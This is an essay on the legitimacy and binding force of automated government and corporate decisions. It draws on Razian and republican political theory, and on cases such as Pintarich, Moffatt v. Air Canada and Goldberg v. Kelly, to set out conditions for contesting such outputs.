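People also want more than accuracy from those who direct them. Two programs might make equally few mistakes even though parliament debated one and a contractor installed the other without telling anybody. The normal justification thesis gives no direct weight to this difference. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate.

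Raz added a condition that may be hard for automated systems to meet. Something can be an authority only if the people subject to it can know that it passes the tests, since otherwise they obey it only by luck. Placani doubts that people can often know this, even of ordinary authorities. They may be unable to compare the value of getting a matter right with the value of deciding it for themselves, and "right" may be too vague for them to tell whether following the authority helps. She also argues that passing the tests justifies people only in acting as if the authority were legitimate, not in believing that it is. That may be enough for a council officer with a queue of applications, but not for an applicant who wants to know whether he has wronged anyone by refusing to accept an answer.

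Statistics may not help him. Suppose that the program is right for 900 of 1,000 applicants, but gets 30 wrong among the 50 who have a rare condition for which the medical form has no box. It is then wrong for 60 per cent of them and about 7 per cent of everyone else. By Raz's test nobody should follow it in those 50 cases, yet the council could truthfully announce that it is right nine times out of ten. Counting the errors also requires somebody to establish the right answers independently, which is much harder for a disputed asylum claim than for a parking permit.

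*Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) describes the most powerful AI systems as so inscrutable that they could hardly meet even basic criteria of legitimacy, such as publicity. For Raz's purposes, though, people do not need to understand how a system works if they have good evidence of how often it is right in cases like theirs. Mr D had no such evidence about the program that ended his visa, even though it was simple enough to understand.

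### Freedom from an official's will

Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that the missing author is an advantage. They start from an idea of freedom that Philip Pettit and other "neo-republican" philosophers defend. On this view, a slave whose kindly master never interferes with her is still not free, because she depends on his continued kindness. Pettit calls this *domination*, and it exists wherever an agent has uncontrolled power to interfere intentionally and arbitrarily with someone's choices. Laws reduce domination by controlling rulers, but somebody has to apply them, and an officer with discretion brings back some of the dependence. Their example is a police power to search people on "reasonable suspicion". Even if citizens have an equal say in the standard and can contest each search, reviewers will often defer to the officer, which leaves the person in the street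 at his mercy.

Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system takes the will out of this step. It is not an agent, so it cannot dominate anyone. If it is transparent, people can plan around its criteria, and nobody's fate depends on anyone's mood or on showing enough deference. They also think that rule by Nobody, which Arendt saw as a tyranny, offers people a way to live together as equals. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has written favourably of inherited laws because nobody has to treat the dead as social superiors, and Sparks and Jayaram make the same argument for programs.

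These arguments answer one objection to authority, but they do not show that automated outputs bind people. Wolff rejected authority because it puts another person's will in place of one's own, and an output that nobody willed does not obviously do that. A flood does not dominate anyone either, and nobody has a duty to obey it, so accepting the output still requires a separate positive reason.

Sparks and Jayaram respond to the objection that a program transmits the will of whoever set it up. They argue that criteria laid down in advance are already better than a fresh choice in each case, because whoever made them has not singled anybody out. They accept that this is not enough, since a bank that uses a program to decide on loans without giving its customers a say still imposes its will on them. On their account, automation reduces domination if the people's representatives or their delegates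 put the system in place, citizens can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept.

Mr D's case met these conditions only in part. The government had published the regulation, but he found no way to contest the result. After the visa ended automatically, he still depended on the will of whichever officer opened his next application. Automation has removed a junior officer's discretion, but section 495B creates a similar dependence on the Minister, who is free to let a decision stand when the program that made it malfunctioned. This comes close to what Pettit means by domination.

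Other neo-republicans doubt that domination needs a dominator. In a caste system, the rules themselves give some people a lower standing, whoever applies them, and a program could apply such rules with perfect consistency. Sparks and Jayaram respond that a program never acts in bad faith, and that its designers can restrict it to acceptable factors more reliably than anyone can restrict a human official. But the designers have to choose those factors, and a bad choice would affect every case the same way.

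Sparks and Jayaram also give reasons for keeping some human discretion. They expect that most people would be uneasy if a machine sentenced someone to prison, even if the sentence were just. One explanation is that a human judge could in principle be put on trial herself, so her judgment comes from a community of equals. They doubt that this is enough. If a society chose its lifetime rulers by lot in childhood, any of the ruled could have been a ruler, but nobody would call it a democracy.

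Sparks and Jayaram suggest that an official who judges people is also open to their judgement. Because she is vulnerable to their blame and resentment, they have some influence over how the law applies to them. They can criticise a program but cannot sensibly resent it. They can blame its designer, but he is far from the case and may truthfully say that he could not have foreseen it. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure how much this matters, and remark that society "isn't like a marriage".

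Discretion is also absent from a lottery, which Sparks and Jayaram mention as perhaps the right procedure for a military draft. Nobody chooses the result, and everyone is equal in having no influence over it. A conscript whose number is drawn may still have a duty to report, but that duty comes from the law that set up the draft. If he suspected tampering, he would complain to the office that ran the draw.

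## The view that the institution is always the author

Many lawyers would say that the conscript has the right idea. On this view, an office is the author of any letter it sends, whether a clerk typed it or a program assembled it, and it doesn't matter whether the program has a will. Talk of authorless outputs mainly helps the office avoid answering for them. As with any other decision of that office, the recipient has to accept the output if it is lawful and can challenge the office if it is not.

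The claim that the institution is always the author could be a description of what courts and legislators already do or a demand that they do it. As a description it is false, because in 2018 an Australian court let a tax office disown a letter sent in its name, though the same case is a good argument for the demand.

### How an act becomes someone else's

A department or company cannot itself sign a document or make a telephone call, so lawyers need rules of attribution, under which one person's act counts as someone else's. Such rules are much older than computers. Australia's *Migration Act 1958* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1958) contains several. Under section 496, the Minister may delegate a power to an officer, who then uses it subject to the Minister's directions. Under section 493, which concerns prosecutions and civil penalties, an employee's conduct within the scope of her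 authority counts as her company's, unless the company shows that it took reasonable precautions. A prosecutor can also prove the company's intent by proving hers.

Both rules lead back to a person who had something in mind, but section 495A does not. In that section, which LSJ's *Computer says no* dates to 2001, Parliament attributed programs' decisions to the Minister even though the Minister does not think about each visa. An official to whom the Minister delegates the power to grant or refuse visas does have to think, because section 497 allows the delegate to leave every task to others except "the taking of a decision in each case".

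The same Act contains legal fictions about applicants. If the Minister posts a letter from one Australian address to another by the prescribed method, the recipient is treated as having received it seven working days after its date, even if she never opened the envelope. Few people find this strange, because no department could operate if it had to prove that people had read their post. Supporters of the institutional view see section 495A similarly, as a practical rule that leaves no doubt about who is responsible.

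The rule applies only to the parts of the Act on visa applications and grants, and to any other provision the Minister adds by a formal instrument. The regulation that ended Mr D's visa is not on the list in the Act, so section 495A would cover it only if a minister had added it. Attributing a decision to the Minister also does not make it correct or lawful.

### Mr Pintarich's letter

In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told Joseph Pintarich, who had filed four years of tax returns late, that he owed $1,156,787.72, including about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, which it may do if, for example, special circumstances make that fair and reasonable. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

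The two men spoke by telephone in early December. Celantano's notes record that he wanted the tax paid in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered him saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked Celantano to put this in writing so that he could show it to his bank.

Celantano keyed details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter and sent it from another location without him reading it first. In the letter, which bore a Deputy Commissioner's name, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest up to that date. This was about $17,000 more than the tax and about $318,000 less than the total on the November statement. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. He told the court there were "hundreds of template letters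 around".

The bank relied on the letter when it lent Pintarich the money, and he paid the whole sum on the due date. Three weeks later Celantano told the accountant that the office was still considering the interest. In May 2015 the office refused to cancel most of the interest and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. A Deputy Commissioner later wrote that the office had issued the December letter in error. The office also pointed out that the statements it sent Pintarich in December and January still showed the interest as owing. In May 2016 it agreed to cancel part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already cancelled nearly all of it in December 2014 and had no power to decide again.

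All three appeal judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, accepted the lump sum in full settlement, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. The letter was the outward expression, but Celantano had not reached any conclusion about the interest. He did not think he was allowed to, since he wrongly believed that he could not cancel more than $75,000. The two judges took their test from an earlier case in which a tribunal member had signed his decision but the registry had not yet sent it. Nobody in that case doubted that he had made up his mind, and the dispute was about whether he could still change it. The two judges accepted that people might think the result unfair to Pintarich, but thought such a situation "unlikely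 to arise very often".

Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought that this might soon be "an artefact of the past", because several departments already relied on programs to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the conduct was normal practice for the agency and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, but a letter from the tax officer who was handling the taxpayer's request and had the power to grant it would pass.

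Kerr compared Celantano to someone who dictates a letter, gets a different one back by mistake, and signs it without checking. He also observed that a court order is still an order when it fails to express what the judge intended, which is why courts have a procedure for correcting slips. And he found it artificial for the office to accept that its letter gave Pintarich until 30 January to pay while denying that it settled the interest.

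As Kerr explained, the office could also have relied on the *Bhardwaj* case to argue that Celantano had made a decision but an invalid one. It would then have had to show a serious legal error. Instead it argued that there had been no decision at all, which required only Celantano's evidence about what he had been thinking.

### Who gains when there is no decision

Because the letter had no author, the tax office was not bound by it. Yet the office had chosen the template system and sent the letter unread, while Pintarich had done exactly what the letter required. The majority's test applies equally to both sides, but usually only the office can produce evidence of what its officer had in mind.

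The test would not always favour the office. If nobody has made a decision, things stay as they were, so whoever was better off before gains. Pintarich already owed the interest, and without a decision he went on owing it. If the template had instead produced a refusal that nobody intended, he could have argued that this was no decision either, but he would only have been back in the queue, still in debt. Mr D, by contrast, had a visa, and without a decision to cancel it he might have kept it. But the department described his visa as "ceasing" under the regulation, in which case no decision was needed. An office has a considerable advantage over the people it deals with if it can argue in some cases that no decision was made and in others that none was required.

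The ruling is narrower than it might seem. It concerned a power to cancel interest, no provision like section 495A applied, and both sides accepted that only a decision could cancel the interest. When a computer grants a traveller's visa under section 495A, the grant does not depend on whether a person considered it.

### Companies and their chatbots

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. Moffatt visited Air Canada's website the same day, and its chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not refund the difference.

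In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline denied liability for information provided by its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one page against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. The tribunal ordered it to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

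Moffatt did better than Pintarich mainly because the legal question was different. The tribunal held that the airline had been careless about what it told its customers, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. These findings did not depend on anybody's state of mind, and the tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had changed the airline's fare policy or that anybody at the airline had decided to give Moffatt a discount.

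Pintarich tried to make similar arguments, but too late. At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether he wanted to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the office could not go back on a statement he had relied on. He said yes, but all three judges refused permission because the office would have run its case differently had he raised these points at the trial. Kerr said the arguments were "not without potential merit". The case therefore leaves open whether a tax office is responsible for what its templates say, as an airline is for what its chatbot says. Australian courts have generally been reluctant to let an official's assurances limit a power that parliament has conferred.

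### Naming an author by statute

Legislators can avoid the problem in Pintarich by saying in advance whose decision an output is. Australian legislators have done so repeatedly but not very consistently. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) found 46 instances of primary legislation authorising automated decisions, some with safeguards and some without. The year before, the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automation to raise debts against welfare recipients, had criticised this piecemeal approach and recommended a single framework.

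According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a system that makes decisions under legislation needs express authority, and the provision must nominate "a natural person", by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. Government drafters usually do this by treating the system's decision as that person's. But the list of usual nominees includes "the entity itself" for agencies with their own legal personality, and an agency is not a natural person. Engin and colleagues were also unclear about whether the responsible party must be a natural person.

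German law attaches conditions to attribution. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. Such a decision is the authority's own. When an authority uses automatic means, section 24 requires it to consider relevant facts that the person has supplied and the automatic process would miss. A rule as specific as the one that ended Mr D's visa could probably satisfy section 35a, but under section 24 an officer would have had to read what his lawyer sent.

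German law would also have treated Pintarich's letter differently. Under section 43 of the same Act, a decision takes effect with the content the authority communicated to the person, and the tax code has a similar rule. Pintarich would probably not have owed the interest unless the office corrected or withdrew its letter, and it would have had to justify doing so. However, a program could not have decided his request by itself, because whether cancelling interest is "fair and reasonable" is a matter of judgement.

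In June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC, the French Constitutional Council considered a law that allowed public bodies to make individual decisions solely by algorithm. The senators who challenged the law were worried partly about "self-learning" systems, whose rules no public body would have set. The Council upheld the law, reasoning that the administration would only be applying rules and criteria that the responsible body had defined beforehand, so the government was not giving up its power to make rules. Because that reasoning does not apply to a system that writes its own rules, the Council held that an algorithm able to revise its rules without the responsible body's control and approval cannot be the sole basis of an individual decision. The body must also understand its system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case.

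Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, reached a similar position in disputes over the posting of schoolteachers. After a large recruitment drive, the education ministry had used a program to assign teachers to posts, and some were sent to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got better posts. In ruling 2270 of April 2019, the court treated the algorithm as an administrative rule made by people, and held that the teachers and judges must be able to know everything about it, starting with who its authors were. In ruling 8472 of December 2019, it added that the decision must be attributable to the body that holds the power to make it, and that this body must be able to check whether the program's choices are logical and lawful. Drawing on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, it also required a human contribution capable of confirming or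 refuting the result.

The difference between these approaches affects whether an output can bind anyone. Under section 495A the Minister is the author because parliament says so, and would still be the author if nobody in the department understood the program. In France and Italy a public body can claim an output as its own only if it can do some of what authors do, such as explain and check the result. The second approach gives the person concerned a better reason to accept the output as the office's decision, and gives the office a reason to avoid systems it cannot explain.

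### Australia since 2025

Australian legislators have recently moved further from the German rule. A bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations". iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government's explanation of the bill defined these to include exercising a discretion and forming "a state of mind". On that wording, parliament would supply by definition the state of mind that Pintarich's letter lacked. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would automate judgements about people's most basic rights while making the results harder to review.

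The House of Representatives amended the bill on 1 July 2026, and more changes followed in August, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). The department has since announced that Parliament passed the bill, so the enacted wording on computers may differ from the version Santow criticised.

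The general framework that the royal commission recommended still does not exist. The government consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, and according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), officials were still considering what to do. By July 2026 the government had asked the Attorney-General to lead the work. In September Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own bill, which she presented partly as a response to the aged care assessment tool. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) proposes a single standard for the whole government, with disclosure of where agencies use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review.

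Disclosure matters because people can't hold an office responsible for a program's output unless they know a program was used. iTnews also reports that the Australian information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and nine more mentioned the subject without confirming it. From 10 December 2026 the Privacy Act will require both agencies and companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026). This should tell people that a program may be involved, though not necessarily that one decided their own case.

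### The minister who is not a person

Albania has made the most literal attempt to put a program in an official position. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI system called Diella as the cabinet member in charge of public procurement. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), he promised that it would be immune to bribes and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Sparks and Jayaram might see the appeal, since a company that lost a contract would no longer have to wonder whether an official disliked it.

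Diella seems to have much less legal status than a minister. President Bajram Begaj's decree gave Rama responsibility for setting up and running it. Under the Albanian constitution, only someone eligible for election to parliament can become a minister. A losing bidder who wanted to challenge an award would have to bring the challenge against the public body that bought the goods.

A lawsuit over Diella's appearance has followed the same pattern. bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for 'AI minister'* (2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha alleges the government used her face and voice without permission. She says her contract covered only a digital assistant on the state's online services platform. According to the Tirana Times, she is suing the Council of Ministers, a state-owned company, the state's information technology agency and Rama, but not Diella,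 and has asked Tirana's Administrative Court to suspend the "minister" until it gives a final ruling. The case concerns an actor's rights over her image, so she could win it without the court deciding whether a program can hold office. Start Magazine's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up* also reports corruption investigations involving the people who created Diella. Even if a program cannot take a bribe, the people who build and run it could still corrupt a tender.

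### Is paying for an output the same as being its author?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that no one can be held responsible for some of the things machines do. We normally blame a machine's operator only if he could have known what it would do and had control over it. A program that keeps learning after its release may do things that neither its makers nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that we must either stop using such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of their actions.

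One reply is that the disputed cases rarely involve unpredictable programs. The Attorney-General's Department describes most of the Australian government's automated systems as relatively simple and based on fixed rules. No learning program misled Pintarich, and Celantano would have seen the problem if he had read one page. Another reply is that the law often makes people answer for things they could not predict. An employer may have to pay for the carelessness of an employee whom it chose and trained well, because it runs the business and takes the profits. Likewise, an office can answer for its choice to install an unpredictable program.

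The second reply weakens the view more than it appears to, because being liable for an output is different from being its author in the sense that matters for obedience, and the view requires both. If a dog bites a visitor, the owner may have to pay, but nobody thinks that the owner told the visitor anything. *Moffatt* establishes only liability. Air Canada had to compensate a customer for what the chatbot told him, and went on denying that this was its policy. An institution that wants people to obey its program has to adopt the output as its own directive, even when it is inconvenient. The tax office would have met this standard if it had honoured the letter.

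Responsibility may also disappear because too many people share it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. Somebody wrote the sentence about interest in Pintarich's letter, somebody else set up the bulk mailing, Celantano filled in the fields, and a Deputy Commissioner lent his name. Each of them could fairly say that the letter was not his doing. The law therefore attributes such letters to the office, so that the taxpayer does not have to find out who wrote the sentence.

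But attributing a decision to an office, or to the person who heads it, does not ensure that anyone puts things right. Thompson was suspicious of leaders who announce that they take full responsibility, because the announcement can end the questions. After the automatic cancellations of job seekers' payments, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the head of the employment department had also failed to set up a "Digital Protections Framework", although parliament had clearly given the department head that legal duty more than three years earlier.

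Blame may instead fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish studied accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447. She argued that public and official accounts focused on the operators, who had only limited control over complex automated systems. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, she argued, the nearest person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

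Provisions like section 495A offer junior staff some protection from blame, since the decision belongs to the Minister and not to the officer at the counter. The risk returns if the law requires an employee to approve each output, because the office can then point to her signature. In Pintarich's case, nobody blamed Celantano, but his failure to read the letter allowed the office to avoid being bound by it. If he had read it, noticed the sentence about interest and sent it anyway, his employer would have found it much harder to argue that nobody had made a decision.

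The institutional view is most useful for working out whom to sue, and less useful for getting an output changed. If a computer refused a visa under section 495A, the applicant would know that the decision was legally the Minister's, but the limits in section 495B might prevent the Minister from replacing it. The applicant would then have to hope that a tribunal or court would hear the case.

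## The view that an output binds only while it can be challenged

On the last of the four views, whether the visa applicant gets a hearing matters much more than who wrote the refusal. A *point of contestation* is a place in a procedure where someone with the power to change an output has to listen to an objection. An output that nobody wrote can bind the person it concerns if the procedure has such a point, but without one, even a letter that the Minister wrote personally forces the applicant to comply without binding her.

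### Authors and editors

Philip Pettit, whose idea of domination Sparks and Jayaram borrowed, had to explain how people could be free from uncontrolled power under a government that taxes and punishes them whether or not they agree. In *Republicanism* (1997) he answered that they must be able to effectively contest decisions that go against their interests or ideas. He argued that this requires officials to decide on grounds that others can dispute, a channel for raising disputes, and a suitable forum to hear them. He rejected the traditional answer, that the people have consented, because hardly anyone consents to a particular decision, and someone who agreed long ago may still be at the mercy of whoever holds office now.

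In later work he compared citizens to authors and editors. Elections make them, very indirectly, the authors of what the government does. When they challenge particular decisions, they act as editors, who write little but control what appears. The comparison suits automated outputs, since a text can have an editor even if its author is hard to identify.

Pettit's theory is mainly about freedom, and it needs a further argument to explain obedience. If a woman can get an office to correct a wrong decision, she is not at its mercy, and she has reason to challenge the decision instead of evading it. The procedure also protects other people, and it would protect nobody if everyone ignored the results they disliked. She should therefore accept the result of a fair challenge even if she still thinks it wrong. If she has no way to object, the office is asking her to accept whatever it does, and it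 is hard to see why she should.

Contestability cannot be enough by itself to make a decision binding. Suppose a gang collecting protection money opens a complaints desk, hears shopkeepers patiently and refunds anyone it has overcharged. The shopkeepers still owe nothing, because the gang had no right to charge them. An office also needs a right to decide the matter, which it would normally get from accepted rules of the kind Hart described. The contestability view is therefore less of a rival to Hart's than it first appears.

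A more sensible version of this view requires that the person had a fair opportunity to challenge the output, even if she has since lost the challenge or let the opportunity pass. Every system of appeals ends with a judge whose ruling nobody reviews, and time limits close most cases sooner. If decisions stopped binding once they could no longer be challenged, no final judgment would bind anyone.

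### A hearing before the money stops

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) is the best-known legal statement of the idea that officials must hear an objection before they act. Twenty New Yorkers on public assistance sued because officials had stopped their payments, or were about to, without notice or a hearing. Officials had cut off Juan DeJesus, for example, because he refused counselling for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. They restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, but apparently without settling whether he was right.

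After the suits began, the city required caseworkers with doubts to discuss them with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree before the city sent a letter giving its reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could send in a written statement. If the official upheld the decision, the payments stopped at once. The recipient had to wait until then to give evidence in person and question witnesses at an independent hearing.

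Mr D would have been better off with this procedure than with the one he faced, but the Court held that it violated the constitutional guarantee of *due process*, which forbids a state to take someone's property without a fair procedure. A later hearing might return the money, but until then people who qualify for welfare have nothing to live on, and the search for food and rent leaves them less able to fight the case. The Court contrasted them with a blacklisted government contractor, who can usually get by financially until a hearing.

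The Court also required that the recipient be able to speak to the official who decides. Most recipients could not write effectively or pay anyone to do it for them, and the Court did not trust a caseworker who had gathered the evidence against a recipient to present the recipient's side. The official had to give reasons, rely only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and have taken no part in the decision under review. The hearing did not have to resemble a trial, and a state could avoid holding two hearings by continuing payments until the full one.

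Justice Hugo Black dissented. He thought the majority had written its own idea of fairness into the Constitution and left the government helpless to stop paying people it owed nothing, many of whom could never repay the money. He also predicted that officials would investigate people for longer before giving them any benefit, because it would be so hard to take away. The longer wait falls on applicants who never appear in an appeal, so anyone who wants hearings before automated cuts has reason to check what happens to first applications.

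In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Court declined to extend the rule to disability benefits, which do not depend on financial need. It told judges to weigh the person's interest, the errors that an extra safeguard would prevent, and the government's interests, including cost. American law therefore requires an early hearing mainly where waiting would ruin someone. The contestability view is compatible with this, because a later challenge is enough if winning it can undo the loss.

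### When programmers make the rules

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, describes how these safeguards failed when American states automated welfare. Colorado's system applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, although the law allowed no such limits. It also asked people seeking food stamps whether they were beggars. Programmers had created new rules while translating the existing ones into code, and no legislator had seen them.

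The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no *audit trail*, a record of the facts and rules behind each step, so officials could not give people adequate reasons. At a hearing, an officer who is impartial between human witnesses may still trust the computer over all of them. This is a case of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Courts disqualify officers who have a personal stake in a case, but not those who trust computers too much. Citron proposed that agencies keep audit trails, that hearing officers explain how far they relied on the computer, and that independent experts write test cases to run through a program before anyone uses it.

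An expert witness could show an officer where a program had gone wrong, but only at great expense. Citron quotes James Grimmelmann, who compared the task to finding one broken needle in a field of other needles. Under the *Mathews* test, a court would probably refuse to make the government pay for it. Citron argues that the test gets the costs and benefits wrong, because correcting a program benefits every later case at almost no extra cost, whereas a full hearing for one suspended pupil doesn't make the next pupil's hearing any cheaper.

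Suppose that the expert costs $50,000 and has a one in four chance of finding a fault, and that the claimant stands to lose $5,000. The expected gain is $1,250 if only her case is counted, but $500,000 if the same fault would cost 400 people $5,000 each. The expected gain equals the expert's fee at 40 people. In general, the expert is worth paying for if *p* × *N* × *b* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of finding a fault, *N* the number of people it affects, *b* what each would lose and *C* the expert's fee. A court that looks only at the case before it in effect sets *N* to 1.

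Calo and Citron (2021) later extended the criticism beyond procedure in *The Automated Administrative State*. Legislators give agencies wide powers because they trust the agencies' expertise. An agency that cannot explain its own program's results has given up some of the expertise that justified its powers.

### How much people need to understand

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He separates the privacy complaint that such systems gather data secretly from the complaint that nobody can follow how they reach decisions. On the second, he argues that a procedure that coerces people is legitimate only if they can take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both, so in his view it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

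Suppose a tax office tells a shopkeeper only that its program picks out the people most likely to be evading tax. Danaher thinks this is too little, because officials who treat people as equals must let them examine and criticise the factors the program uses, though not every line of code. He compares this to Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts stock on whichever shelf is free. The workers know what the system is for, but they cannot find anything without it. Likewise, the shopkeeper knows only the program's purpose and can object only to the result. Danaher expects officials to find it hard to explain more, partly because companies keep their code secret and partly because many programs now derive their own rules from data.

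Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that people with power owe explanations to the whole political community, whose reasonably competent members must be able to tell whether others are using power over them legitimately. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, a note from Seth Lazar's research group on the final version, adds that they must be able to challenge that power. The public and the person affected need different explanations, and an office could give either one without the other. A man who has lost a benefit needs to know which fact counted against him, while the public needs to know who approved the system and how often it goes wrong.

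Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies to Danaher that opacity does not harm legitimacy by itself, but does when it leads rulers to violate people's rights or fail in their duties to the public. Volkov argues that programs are not subject to such duties in the relevant sense. The offices that use them do have these duties, so a department that owes Mr D a reason still owes him one after installing a program that cannot give it. Here the contestability view needs the lawyers' view that the institution is always responsible, because somebody must have a duty to give him a hearing.

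Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without drawing on political philosophy. The complaint has some force here. Danaher asks when a coercive procedure is legitimate, and the majority in *Goldberg* asked what a state must do before it stops a payment. Neither directly asks whether the recipient has a duty to accept the result, so the view has to rely on the further step from Pettit's account of freedom.

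### Five conditions

In Pettit's sense, people control a decision by objecting to it only if a sound objection is likely to change it. A sound objection can fail for many reasons, and other writers have added to those that the Court and Citron identified.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) calls for "a credible second look" in which reviewers have guaranteed access to whatever they need, including material about the system as a whole when a person's result depends on it. Deadlines should be short, an office's silence should not count as a refusal, and a company should not be able to choose which cases its reviewers may hear. Abiri warns that when appeals change nothing, people learn that the process is "a performance". But by legitimacy Abiri means people's belief that power is rightful, which is closer to *de facto* authority. He cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which the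 mere form of legality made Chinese respondents regard even online censorship as more legitimate. A hollow appeal might likewise persuade people to accept decisions without giving them any duty to do so.

American due process applies only to the state, so it does not help someone turned down by a bank's program. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. They distinguish procedures that the law spells out from those it leaves to the organisation, and bare rights to object from rights that come with a standard for judging the result. The standard matters because without one, a lender can hear an objection and refuse again for any reason it likes.

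The procedure for challenging an output matters because it determines who bears the cost. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, an American cardholder can dispute a charge in writing within 60 days for little more than the price of a stamp. The card company must answer within two billing cycles and may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

A working point of contestation therefore has to meet five conditions.

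| Condition | What it requires | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The person learns of the decision and that she can challenge it | Supreme Court, Citron |
| A usable reason | She knows which facts and rules produced the output, in enough detail to dispute them | Citron, Danaher, Lazar |
| A reviewer with information and power | Someone who took no part in the decision can check it and change it | Pettit, Supreme Court, Abiri |
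| Timing | The review comes before the harm, or the office leaves things as they were until it is over | Supreme Court |
| A bearable cost | She can make her case with the money, time and skills she has | Supreme Court, Kaminski and Urban |

An office can meet each of the five conditions for most people but meet all five for only a minority. If each condition held for four people in five, and the failures were unrelated, all five would hold for only about a third of people (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the failures probably overlap, since someone who cannot read the notice is also likely to struggle with the form.

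### A right to a better machine

Even a procedure that meets all five conditions could make decisions worse. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq found no general justification for a right to have a human decide one's case, whether in accuracy, in people's interest in taking part or in the need for reasoned and individual treatment. A hearing before a tired or prejudiced official is not better because the official is human. Huq thinks a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, enforceable in court, would usually be preferable. In the statistical sense, a program is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens. For example, of every 100 people it gives a 20 per cent chance of missing a court date, about 20 miss it.

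Huq's case is stronger when reviewers make things worse, as did the officer whose overrides raised the number of wrong parking permit decisions from 100 to 120. Danaher also reports, without endorsing it, Tal Zarsky's argument that privileged majorities may prefer human discretion because it tends to favour them.

But a right to contest an output, unlike a right to a human decision, lets the program decide the ordinary cases and requires only that someone can correct it. Calibration, moreover, is a property of groups. A program whose estimates are right on average may have confused one man's record with his brother's, and his birth certificate would reveal the mistake when a check of the averages would not. Huq's right would also need ways to contest the program, because nobody can tell from a single score whether it is well calibrated. A regulator or an expert would have to be able to examine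 the whole system and demand changes. Huq's objection succeeds against hearings where the person has no new fact and simply disagrees with the estimate, since the officer then has little to go on except a hunch.

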